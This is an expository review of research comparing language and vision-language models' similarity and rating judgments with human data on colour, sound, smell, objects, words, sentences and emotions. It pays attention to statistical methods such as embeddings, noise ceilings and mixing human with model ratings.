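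Other results suggest that the ratings drew on textbook knowledge. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves for 10 of the 13 octave pairs and used the word "articulation" in 78% of its explanations for consonants. These explanations may not describe how it arrived at the ratings, but they show that it had learned the relevant theory. With the original frequencies, the models also tended to exaggerate the octave effect compared with people, as one would expect from a rater who had learned that octaves are supposed to sound alike but had never heard one.

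In a separate experiment, people and models chose from 15 names for each of 330 colours, in English or Russian. GPT-4 reproduced the Russian use of separate names for darker and lighter blue. It named colours less well when the researchers gave it CIELAB coordinates instead of hex codes, although its similarity ratings remained good after the same change. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 learned the names largely from hex codes, which are common in web pages.

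Later studies also suggest that much of this knowledge depends on particular words. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) compared small open models' internal representations of colour descriptions with CIELAB distances. The best match across layers was three to four times higher for descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", than for those without one, such as "dull teal". They didn't test whether people could picture the right colour from the second kind of description, so some of the gap may come from vague wording.

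Marjieh and colleagues did not test smell. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model configurations on 1,010 questions about smell. Each question had two versions, one giving the molecules' names and the other a notation for their structure. Accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher on average with names. The models had apparently learned what people write about a named substance more than how structure relates to smell. The best model answered 64.4% of the questions correctly.

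Both sources probably contribute, and the 2024 study can't separate them. For a surrogate, the difference matters most where people's judgments depart from the theory. The octave effect, for instance, is well established for Western listeners. A model that relies on music theory might give the same ratings for listeners elsewhere, even if they hear octaves differently. A model would also have little basis for rating new sounds or flavours that nobody has written about.

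### Rating words for sight, smell and movement

A model can accurately rate how similar red is to orange without accurately rating how much people use their senses when they think of a flower. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested the second kind of rating. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated about 4,442 words on 18 features for which human ratings already existed. Seven features were non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, including how much people experience a thing by smelling it, and five concerned movements of parts of the body.

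The researchers compared each model's agreement with individual people against the agreement between one person and another. They counted the comparisons in which the model's agreement was not significantly lower:

| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 was the only one of the four models to succeed on any of the sensory and motor features. The steep decline across all four therefore mostly reflects the results of the three weaker models, though GPT-4 declined too. Matching one person is also a much lower standard than matching a panel's average.

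These results are compatible with the high correlations for pitch and colour. A hex code specifies a colour exactly, and people have written a great deal about how colours relate, but they seldom write about how much the torso is involved in experiencing a flower. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a similar weakness when language models judge objects from text alone. The models had most trouble predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out when the choice depended on colour or texture.

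Some of the weakness may come from Xu and colleagues' use of rank correlations. Most words have almost nothing to do with taste or smell, so their human ratings cluster near 0, and a rank correlation then depends heavily on tiny differences between them. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary correlations for these two senses were considerably higher than rank correlations. For taste, GPT-4o rated "lemon" 4.49 out of 5, and people rated it 4.45. Even so, all the models they tested matched people less well on the senses than on most other features.

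The evidence on whether training with images helps is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely related to vision. How closely a feature related to vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than their use of images, and Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved no more for colour than for pitch or taste. In Conde and colleagues' study, models that accept images did no better than the others on vision.

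Training on human ratings has a much clearer effect. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, compared GPT-4o-mini's table of distances between words with the human table. The rank correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after the model was trained on people's ratings of 2,358 other words. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English result to 0.58, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. This approach still needs a human panel, but only for some of the words.

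### When the model sees an image

Newer models can look at the items directly. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* compared six models with 20 people who judged photographs in a darkroom. Seven methods of adjusting brightness and colour had each produced a version of the same ten scenes. People and models saw two versions at a time and chose the one with more contrast, the more colourful one, and the better one overall. The rank correlations compare the seven methods:

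| Model | Contrast | Colourfulness | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| Grok-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.54 to 0.64 |

No model did well on all three questions. But there were only seven methods to rank, so even a correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.98.

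The study gives reason not to trust a model merely because its answers are consistent. Claude changed its choice on contrast in 1.9% of trials, but its ranking matched people's at 0.54. GPT-5.2 changed its overall preference in 7.6% of trials and matched people at 0.86.

Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, checked models' colour vision against formulas instead of human judgments. When asked which of two pairs of patches differed more in colour, GPT-5.4 was right on 22 of 24 trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each right on 21. The models also estimated the light's colour temperature, which measures in kelvins how warm or cool it looks. GPT-5.4's average error was 715 kelvins with a standard colour chart but 1,417 with random patches. Gemini's error also rose with random patches, while Claude's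 fell. Familiarity with the chart had apparently helped GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so a model can rely on what it has learned about an item even when shown it.

An image can also make ratings worse when the question isn't about the image. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked five open vision-language models to rate how concrete words are and how easily they bring a picture to mind. Some prompts included a photograph from an image search for the word. The photographs raised the ratings. For words that people find hard to picture, they increased Gemma 3's typical error from 1.66 to 2.67 points on a seven-point scale, and Qwen2.5-VL's from 1.64 to 2.34. For concrete words, the photographs reduced the error in three of the five models.

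Fifty people did the same task for 500 of the words, with either a photograph or a blank white image. The photographs also raised people's ratings, but didn't consistently make them less accurate, as they did the models' ratings. Telling Qwen2.5-VL that the image might be irrelevant and that it should rate only the word reduced its errors on hard-to-picture words but made it less accurate on concrete ones. It is safer to leave out any image that the human raters didn't see.

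### Which results have been repeated

No one appears to have published a repeat of the six sets of similarity ratings with a 2026 frontier model. Kawakita and colleagues' study of 93 colours supports the colour result, but it too used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The image studies test current models, but on related abilities rather than the original ratings.

The closest follow-up, *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026), used the 2024 study's human data for colour, pitch and taste, but compared them with the internal representations of four small open models instead of asking for ratings. Colours formed a circle in the early-middle layers, and tones formed a smooth arc. The overall arrangement of tastes matched the human map well, but the distances between individual pairs matched less well. For all three, the match weakened in later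 layers. The models' ratings might still be good, since a model can use information from an earlier layer when it answers. Loudness, consonants and timbre have not had even this indirect follow-up.

Repeating the whole study would take only 6,500 model ratings, ten for each of the 650 pairs in the six sets. The human data are a bigger problem, because the pitch ratings, which were new when Marjieh and colleagues tested GPT-4, are now public and may be in a current model's training data. A convincing repeat would need new ratings from people, ideally of sounds and colours whose similarities aren't described in textbooks.

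## Objects, words and sentences

Everyday objects differ in their uses and in what people know about them, as well as in how they look, so a map of them needs many more axes than a map of rocks or tones. The largest collection of human similarity judgments of objects, which Takahashi and colleagues used to test image networks, belongs to THINGS, a database of pictures of 1,854 objects. People saw three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how an earlier team gathered the data. The team paid $0.10 for every 20 answers and collected 5.5 million. It discarded 15% of them, mostly because people had answered too fast or too repetitively. The remaining 4.7 million answers, from 12,340 people, equal 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets.

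The third object supplies a context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them as foods if the third object is a table, but if it is wine, they might pair the milk with the wine instead.

### Axes that resist rotation

Researchers usually fit a sparse non-negative embedding to these choices. Every object gets a weight on every axis, no weight can be below 0, and most are close to 0. The similarity of objects i and j is the scalar product of their weights:

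s_ij = Σ x_im x_jm

The probability that people pair i with j and leave out k is

P(i and j) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

Suppose there are three axes, for food, drink and furniture. A tomato has weights of 2, 0 and 0, milk has 1, 1 and 0, wine has 1, 2 and 0, and a table has 0, 0 and 2. The similarity of tomato and milk is 2. When the third item is a table, which has a similarity of 0 to both, people would pair tomato and milk 79% of the time. When the third item is wine, they would do so only 21% of the time, because milk and wine have a similarity of 3. The weights are the same in both cases, so a fixed set of coordinates can account for this effect of context.

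The fitting program searches for weights that make the observed choices probable, with a penalty proportional to the sum of all the weights. This penalty and the ban on negative weights fix the orientation of the axes. As in MDS, rotating the space leaves every scalar product unchanged. But a turn of 45 degrees moves an object at (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), which raises its total weight from 1 to 1.41, and moves an object at (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71), which includes a prohibited negative weight. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, add that without negative weights, axes can't cancel each other out, so each weight shows how much a property contributes to an object's similarities.

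The directions therefore rest on the assumption that each object has only a few important properties. That is plausible for a tomato but less so for a rock, since every rock has some degree of lightness. The number of axes also depends on the data and the fitting method. An early set of 1.46 million judgments gave 49 axes and the full 4.7 million gave 66, while a later fitting method, *VICE* (2022), gave 68. The 66 axes predict 64.1% of choices not used in fitting. Guessing would get 33.3%, and people's inconsistency limits any model to about 67.2%.

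Researchers can also look for such axes using ratings instead of triplets. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) introduces a method that starts from a table of pairwise similarities.

### Which axes two models shared with people

Du and colleagues gave two models the same 4.7 million triplets. GPT-3.5 received the name and a short definition of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the pictures. The researchers kept 66 axes for each model, to match the human number. The correlation with a human axis exceeded 0.4 for 31 of GPT-3.5's axes and 42 of Gemini's.

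People and both models had axes for animals, food, technology and transport. Only people had axes for white, red, black and tube-shaped things. The models tended to divide categories more finely. GPT-3.5, for instance, had separate axes for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks.

The thresholds behind these counts are loose. Two axes that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. The researchers also counted 38 axes as common to people and both models, but for this count they accepted any correlation above 0.2. That is why the total exceeds the 31 axes that GPT-3.5 matched under the stricter rule. The correlations of 0.71 for GPT-3.5 and 0.85 for Gemini measure how well each embedding reproduces the model's own judgments, not how well the model agrees with people.

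GPT-3.5 had little opportunity to use colour, since a definition of a fire engine needn't mention red. Gemini received the pictures, but its embedding still had no axis for red or black. It may have detected the colours but given them too little weight to produce one of the 66 axes, as probably happened with GPT-4o and hue in the rock study. The same reasoning applies to people, who can tell vegetables from other food although their embedding has no vegetable axis.

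The human embedding also needed more axes per object. It kept 95% to 99% of its accuracy with 7 to 13 axes per object, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini. The models' choices apparently depended more often on a single property, usually the category.

Both models are long out of date, but the study's comparison of two ways to obtain similarities from them is still relevant to method. The researchers asked each model to judge triplets and also measured distances between its internal representations. For the open model Qwen2-VL, the judgments correlated with the human similarities at 0.70 and the distances at 0.42. For the text model Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49.

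### An image network with axes that only looked human

Researchers name an axis based on the objects that score highest on it, which is risky. Mahner and colleagues fitted an embedding to VGG-16, an image network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They used the network's internal representations of 24,102 pictures, rather than answers to questions, to calculate which two pictures in each of 20 million triplets were most alike.

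This produced 70 axes, many of which seemed familiar. Twelve people looked at the pictures that scored highest on each axis and gave the axes labels such as "food-related", "round" and "green". The researchers then found the parts of a picture that drove each axis and generated new pictures to maximise its score, and both checks seemed to confirm the labels.

In a direct comparison of the network's axes with the human ones, the best-matched pairs correlated at up to 0.80, but even these pairs scored some pictures differently. The network's animal axis gave low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and wire mesh. Its string axis included thin, curvy objects that weren't string. Cages often appear in photographs of animals, so treating the two alike may help a network name what is in a photograph, which is what it was trained to do, but it doesn't help a person judge similarity.

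Experts who didn't know which axes came from people judged most of the human axes to be about meaning. They judged far more of VGG-16's axes to be about appearance or a mixture of appearance and meaning. Four other networks showed the same bias toward appearance, although it was smaller in CLIP. This difference isn't visible in the overall matrix correlation of 0.55 between VGG-16 and people. A researcher who wants to know whether a surrogate's axis matches the human one should look at the items on which the two differ most, as well as those that score highest on both.

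### What predicts a match in language models

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 open models on 128 of the THINGS objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two named objects was more similar to a third. The researchers turned each model's answers into a 30-dimensional embedding and calculated its Procrustes R² with the human embedding.

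Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a match. For a few models, the researchers could measure R² at successive stages of training:

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After training on example answers | After training on preferences | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.37 | not tested |
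| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Some of the gain could come from models learning to answer the question at all. *Cat, Rat, Meow* shows that this isn't the whole explanation, because it also found gains in models' internal representations, which can be compared without asking the model for an answer. On its word triplets, tuning raised the agreement between Qwen 2.5 7B's representations and people's majority choice from 66% to 79%, though for Llama 3.1 8B it rose only from 81% to 82%.

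By a rough calculation, two unrelated maps of 128 objects, each with 30 equally long axes, would reach an R² of about 0.16 after alignment, and somewhat less if a few axes were much longer than the rest. The lowest R² values in the table are therefore not far above chance.

Training on images had no effect by itself, but it was associated with a slightly worse match once the researchers controlled for the models' other features. The set included few such models, and all the questions were in words, so this doesn't show whether seeing the objects would help. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, report a similar pattern for 12 embedding models. They asked 115 people which of two pairs was more alike. Text-only models agreed with people better overall than models that also handle images, which did worst when both pairs were words.

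Studdiford and colleagues also found that animals and foods matched worse than furniture and containers. This result is less secure because they aligned each category separately. The set has only ten pieces of furniture, fewer than the number of foods, and ten points rotated in 30 dimensions can fit almost any other ten quite well. Comparing each category's fit with its fit under shuffled labels would show whether any difference between categories remains.

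A model's general ability only partly predicted how well it matched people. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, correlated with the match at 0.74, but several open models with much lower scores matched people better than GPT-5.4 did. So did some models small enough to run on a single graphics card. fastText, an older set of word vectors, also did notably well.

 The best match of all came from Qwen 2.5 14B, a mid-sized model from 2024.

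### Word ratings within and between categories

*A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used pairwise ratings and newer models. Eight people had rated how related the words were in all 2,211 pairs of 67 words. Each model gave ratings from 0 to 100 as 24 simulated participants, who differed only in their names, such as "Ms. Olson". The table gives rank correlations with the average human ratings. GloVe is an older collection of word vectors.

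| | All pairs | Same category | Different categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.776 | 0.859 | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.856 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.706 | 0.814 | 0.498 |
| GloVe | 0.643 | 0.801 | 0.485 |

The median correlation between two human raters' tables was 0.504. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of eight such raters has a reliability of about 0.89, so the noise ceiling is about 0.94. By this estimate, GPT-5-mini's ratings are about as close to the true human average as the mean of two people's ratings, and GPT-5.2's are only a little closer than one person's.

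Removing the simulated names roughly halved GPT-5-mini's lead over GPT-5.2, raising GPT-5.2 to 0.738 and leaving GPT-5-mini at 0.774. The names also didn't make the simulated participants' ratings vary as much as people's do, and in other studies more detailed personas haven't either. On a measure of agreement where 1 means all raters give identical ratings, GPT-5-mini's simulated participants scored about 0.95 and the eight people scored 0.49.

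All the models in the table did worse on pairs from different categories. Noise may explain part of the drop. If people rate nearly all such pairs low, the real differences among them are small, and even a perfect surrogate would correlate less well with the average human ratings. But Ogg and colleagues also found a consistent pattern in the models' errors. People rated eyes, ears and fingers as related to most animals, presumably because animals have them or something like them, while the better models rated these pairs near 0.

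Living things also stood out in a study by Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*. Twenty people and five models rated 766 Mandarin words on ten properties. The researchers then tested how well the ratings predicted the brain activity shared by a storyteller and listeners. People and models diverged most on animacy (how alive something is), emotion and how social a word is.

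The models' ratings of pictures matched human judgments less well than their ratings of words. For 55 of the objects, GPT-5-mini's word ratings had a correlation of 0.749 with distances from the human THINGS embedding. Its ratings of THINGS pictures had a correlation of 0.690, even though the embedding comes from people's judgments of pictures. The models did better when they first described each picture and then rated the descriptions.

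GPT-5-mini's word and picture ratings correlated with each other at only 0.625. The nearest equivalent for people is 0.729, the correlation between the eight raters' word ratings and the picture-based embedding, even though these came from different people doing different tasks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) had reported a larger inconsistency of this kind with 30 items. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) summarizes the earlier finding as showing that people's conceptual structure stayed consistent while the models' varied with the task. A map made from one kind of model judgment may therefore not match a map made from another.

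### How near-zero ratings distort a map

Ratings near 0 for pairs from different categories do little harm to a matrix correlation, which depends mostly on the large gap between related and unrelated pairs, but they can distort the layout of a map much more.

Suppose people rate the similarity between animals and body parts at 40 out of 100 on average, and the similarity between tools and either group at 10. Subtracting from 100 gives distances of 60, 90 and 90 between the centres of the three groups. Classical MDS places the centres at the corners of a tall triangle, and the first axis, which runs from tools to the two living groups, accounts for 73% of the spread between groups. If a surrogate instead rates all pairs from different groups 0, the centres are all 100 apart and the triangle is equilateral. Every direction then accounts for 50% of the spread, so there is no longer a main axis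 from living things to tools.

Equally distant categories need one axis fewer than their number, so ten categories take up nine axes of equal length. An analyst who keeps only two or three axes gets an arbitrary view of the categories and may lose the smaller axes that describe differences within them. Nonmetric MDS doesn't solve this problem, because its usual form lets tied pairs fall in any order, and the arrangement of the groups can then depend on the random starting point.

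Distances within a category can still be accurate, so such a map may serve well for choosing similar-looking birds for an experiment, but it would be a poor basis for claims about how people organise the world as a whole. Sparse embeddings are less affected because they normally represent unrelated objects with a scalar product of 0. Triplets may also help, because they require a choice of which two objects belong together even when the model would rate all three as unrelated, as with an ear, a cow and a hammer.

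### Association and type

When asked whether "rat" or "meow" was closer in meaning to "cat", most people chose "meow". In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, all the models without instruction tuning placed "rat" closer. This example and some other evidence, such as GPT-3.5's narrow categories, suggest that people group things by association and models group them by type.

But this is one triplet out of 2,539, chosen to illustrate a disagreement, and the study did not measure how often the two kinds of grouping conflict. Overall, the best representations agreed with the majority of people 82% of the time, as often as the average person did. Ogg and colleagues found that most of the better models captured associations across categories, such as chef and stove or monkey and banana, but not the relation between an animal and its parts. It is reasonable to hypothesise that older models generally favour type over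 association, but this describes newer models poorly.

Answers can also depend on whether the question asks which words are "closer in meaning", "similar" or "related", and the word triplets didn't specify which kind of closeness to use. A surrogate that answers by type might do better if the prompt asked about association, but then the panel should get the same question.

### Sentences

Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues extended the comparison to sentences in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote or collected 240 sentences, including idioms ("I'm feeling under the weather"), sarcasm and Gen Z slang ("This food is gas"). Half were altered versions without the idiom, joke or other feature. They had 211 people and several models rate the sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic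 or concerning.

The researchers first averaged each of the 40 ratings over all the sentences of a type and correlated the human averages with each model's. They then treated each sentence's 40 ratings as coordinates, calculated the distances between sentences, and correlated those distances in the same way. Agreement was generally lower on the distances, especially for idioms and slang. GPT-4 came closest to people on both measures, with correlations of roughly 0.60 to 0.90 on the averages and 0.50 to 0.85 on the distances in the first experiment. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, had a correlation of 0.007 on the distances between sarcastic sentences. Newer Gemma models with 27 and 31 billion parameters came no closer to the human distances than one with 9 billion.

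The paper interprets the gap as a sign that similar answers can come from different underlying representations, but a simpler explanation could account for much of it. If people rate two sentences 8 and 4 for sarcasm and a model rates them 4 and 8, the averages are identical even though the model has the sentences in the wrong order. Distances expose such errors, which averaging over sentences hides. Under either explanation, agreement on average ratings is not enough to justify using a model's ratings to map individual sentences.

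### Mixing human and model judgments

Researchers might add a model's judgments to a small human set if those judgments are cheap and partly right. McKnight and Fyshe (2024) tested this in *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments* with 1.46 million THINGS triplets. GPT-3.5's answers were strongly biased toward certain positions in the list of three objects, so they presented the objects in several orders and took the most common answer. The answers cost $722, about a tenth of what human answers would cost at half a cent each.

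One study fitted embeddings to different mixtures of human and GPT-3.5 answers and compared each with embeddings from a separate human set of the same size. Replacing a quarter of the human answers with GPT-3.5's lowered the matrix correlation by less than 10%. Replacing all of them lowered it by about 60%, to 0.42. Colour axes such as red were among those that GPT-3.5's answers captured worst, which isn't surprising, since the model was given only words.

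Adding GPT-3.5's answers to the human ones, without replacing any, made the match worse at every ratio tested, even when the human set had been cut to an eighth of its size, about 180,000 judgments. As with repeated samples from one model, adding more answers can't cancel out the model's consistent errors.

In the earlier example, where the model's average rating is 0.8 too high and individual people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, adding the model's rating helps only when there are few people. The average of 30 people has an expected squared error of 0.075. Giving the model's rating half the weight raises this to 0.18, because the result is now 0.4 too high on average. With two people, the same weighting lowers the expected squared error from 1.13 to 0.44. Mixing at this weight helps with up to ten people and hurts with more. The human sets that McKnight and Fyshe tested were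 probably all above the equivalent limit, since even three-eighths of the full set gave nearly the same embedding as the whole. A better model would raise that limit.

Models can also supply the features from which similarity is calculated, instead of judging similarity directly. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) started from lists of features that people had written for each concept, such as "has wings". People leave out many features they know to be true, so the researchers used language models to fill the gaps and checked the results against human judgments. They then picked triplets on which the original and expanded lists made opposite predictions. People's choices matched the expanded lists' predictions 86.2% of the time.

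## Emotions and personal values

People differ much more in their emotions and values than in how they see rocks or hear tones. Psychologists have well-known maps of both emotions and values, so researchers know what arrangement to look for in a model's answers.

Maps of emotions usually have two axes: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to agitated. *Music and art* (2025) describes how James Russell arranged eight emotional states in a circle on these axes, then placed 28 emotion words around it in a similar way. Excitement, for example, is pleasant and high in arousal, while boredom is unpleasant and low in arousal. Choi and Weber (2026) report in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* that psychologists increasingly draw the map as a V, with neutral states at the point, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions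 both tend to be high in arousal.

Classical MDS can produce such a V from valence alone, because a scale that compresses large distances bends a line into an arch, and the extra axis would look like arousal. This may have affected Choi and Weber's own maps. They measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a classifier could distinguish them using a model's internal activity, and accuracy can't exceed 100%, however different the emotions are. The maps matched human ratings of 17 emotion words better than chance in 36 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral 7B's 32. Other distance measures gave similar results, but maps that matched the ratings only on valence could also beat chance.

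### People and models rating the same situations

The most detailed comparison of emotions uses appraisals, people's evaluations of a situation, such as how pleasant it is, how much effort it takes and who is responsible. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) covers 270 everyday scenarios, 15 emotions and 17 appraisal questions. Each scenario described a recent event for the reader to imagine and named the emotion they had felt. The researchers recruited 72 people in the United States and kept the answers of 41, which gave about 3.7 ratings per question for each scenario. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered the same questions.

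The overall geometry was similar for people and models. In the human data, emotions of opposite valence were about 1.45 times as far apart as emotions of the same valence, and the ratio was 1.39 to 1.51 for the models. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which points are most spread out, much as classical MDS does. Its first component followed pleasantness and enjoyment for both people and models. For people, the second component depended most on anticipated effort, which psychologists link to arousal, while for the models it depended most on whether oneself or someone else was responsible.

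The models may still have an effort axis, possibly as their third component. Neither people nor models separated the 15 emotions much by effort, so people's second component may mostly describe differences between situations that involve the same emotion.

The second component can also change with the choice of emotions. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined a Gemma model's internal representations of 171 emotions and found that the second component correlated with human arousal ratings at 0.67. When the researchers recalculated the components using only the 45 emotions that had human ratings, the second component no longer corresponded to arousal.

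People and models differed most clearly in how tightly each emotion's scenarios clustered. The researchers treated the scenarios for each emotion as a cloud of points, each with 17 coordinates. They measured the distance between two clouds by how far the points of one would have to move to match the other. They measured the spread within an emotion as the distance between random halves of its scenarios. A ratio of 1 between the two distances would mean that different emotions were no further apart than two halves of the same emotion.

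| | Distance between emotions | Spread within an emotion | Ratio | Ratio with noise added to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | |
| QwQ 32B | 5.31 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.38 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 1.66 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 | 1.80 |

The other five models fell between QwQ and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The larger distances between emotions and the smaller spread within them are partly the same result. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that every question had the same total variance, so more variance between emotions leaves less within them.

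### How much of the difference is noise?

The human averages had a reliability of only 0.44, so more than half of their variance came from disagreement between raters. Some of this disagreement was consistent, since people who differed from the average on one half of their scenarios tended to differ in the same way on the other half. But different people rated each scenario, so even consistent personal differences made scenarios with the same emotion look less alike.

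The researchers tried two corrections. Extrapolating to a panel of unlimited size raised the human ratio from 1.29 to only 1.39. This may be too low, because the formula assumes noise only adds to the spread, but rescaling noisy ratings to a fixed variance also shrinks the real differences between emotions. Adding as much noise to the models' ratings as the human ratings contain closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between their ratios and the human one. Every model still had a higher ratio than people, although QwQ's smaller spread within emotions was no longer consistently significant.

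The models therefore probably treat emotions more categorically than people do, but by much less than the uncorrected ratios suggest. By the Spearman–Brown formula, about 42 ratings per scenario would raise the reliability of the human ratings to 0.90 and give a much firmer answer.

Noise also complicates the finding that models agree with one another about an emotion more than groups of people do. To match the eight models, the researchers randomly divided the 41 people into eight groups. Each group had only about five people, so most scenarios received at most one rating from any given group. The researchers report that their results held up when they controlled for sampling noise, but larger groups would make the comparison fairer.

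Changing the prompt didn't make the models' emotions as varied as people's. Every model stayed more categorical than the human panel even when the prompt left out the emotion's name, and giving the models different nationalities made almost no difference. Personality descriptions lowered the ratio, but those that lowered it most also moved the ratings further from people's. Personas in survey studies can similarly add variety without accuracy. In the open OLMo 3 models, the spread within emotions was already low after the first stage of training, and the larger distances between emotions appeared before the models learned to follow instructions.

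Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, also found strongly categorical maps. They collected 5.5 million triplet judgments from Llama 3.1, based on captions of 2,180 emotional videos, and 7.1 million from Qwen2-VL, which watched the videos. The axes of sparse embeddings built from these judgments mostly followed categories such as fear and amusement. The models' embeddings needed only 1 to 4 axes per video to keep 95% to 99% of their accuracy, compared with 6 to 10 for embeddings based on human ratings. However, the researchers simulated the human triplet choices from earlier ratings, so the difference may partly reflect the task.

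### Valence and arousal

Models match people's ratings of arousal less well than their ratings of valence. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) found this in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, where GPT-4o rated pictures and words that people had already rated. Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026) found it in *REGARD*, where GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.6-35B judged the emotional tone of model-written texts about people, places and events in post-Soviet countries. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) reports the same difference for ready-made word vectors, and *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports it for directions inside a language model.

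| Source of the ratings | Items | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | pictures | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | words | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.6-35B, averaged | 300 texts | 0.845 | 0.565 |
| Word vectors | 13,915 words | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Directions inside a language model | 44,728 words | 0.71 | 0.23 |

People also agree less about arousal than about valence, which lowers the noise ceiling. In the study of post-Soviet topics, three people rated each of the 300 texts. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.527 for valence and 0.284 for arousal. If alpha is taken as the reliability of a single rating, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.77 for valence and 0.54 for arousal. The noise ceilings are the square roots of these reliabilities, 0.88 and 0.74.

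The model judges reached 96% of the ceiling on valence but only 77% on arousal. If they had also reached 96% on arousal, their correlation with people would have been 0.71 instead of 0.565. Human disagreement thus accounts for about half of the drop from the valence correlation of 0.845.

Most of the other half seems to come from disagreement between the two models, whose ratings correlated at 0.887 on valence but only 0.461 on arousal. Correcting for noise in both the model and human ratings raises the correlation between them to about 0.99 for valence and 0.97 for arousal. The shared part of the two models' arousal ratings therefore appears to follow human ratings closely, and averaging more models might help.

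This is a rough estimate, because the agreement between the models comes from a much larger set of texts and the correction assumes that the models make unrelated errors. They may share some errors. For example, their average arousal rating for a text praising a scientist's enormous contribution was 0.50, while people's was 0.25.

Missing context is unlikely to be the main reason that the arousal of single words is hard to judge, though *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* suggests that the lack of a situation could make it harder. GPT-4o did hardly better on pictures than on words, and the two judges did worse on whole texts.

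The choice of words matters more. Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, had four models rate 695 words that children learn early. The rank correlation between the models' arousal ratings and people's was below 0.45 for all four models, including GPT-4o, which scored 0.79 on the other set of words. Early words may vary less in arousal than words chosen for their emotional content. Halving the spread of the ratings would lower a correlation of 0.79 to about 0.54 if the errors stayed the same size. The models also rated all the words in one long prompt, which may have made their answers less accurate.

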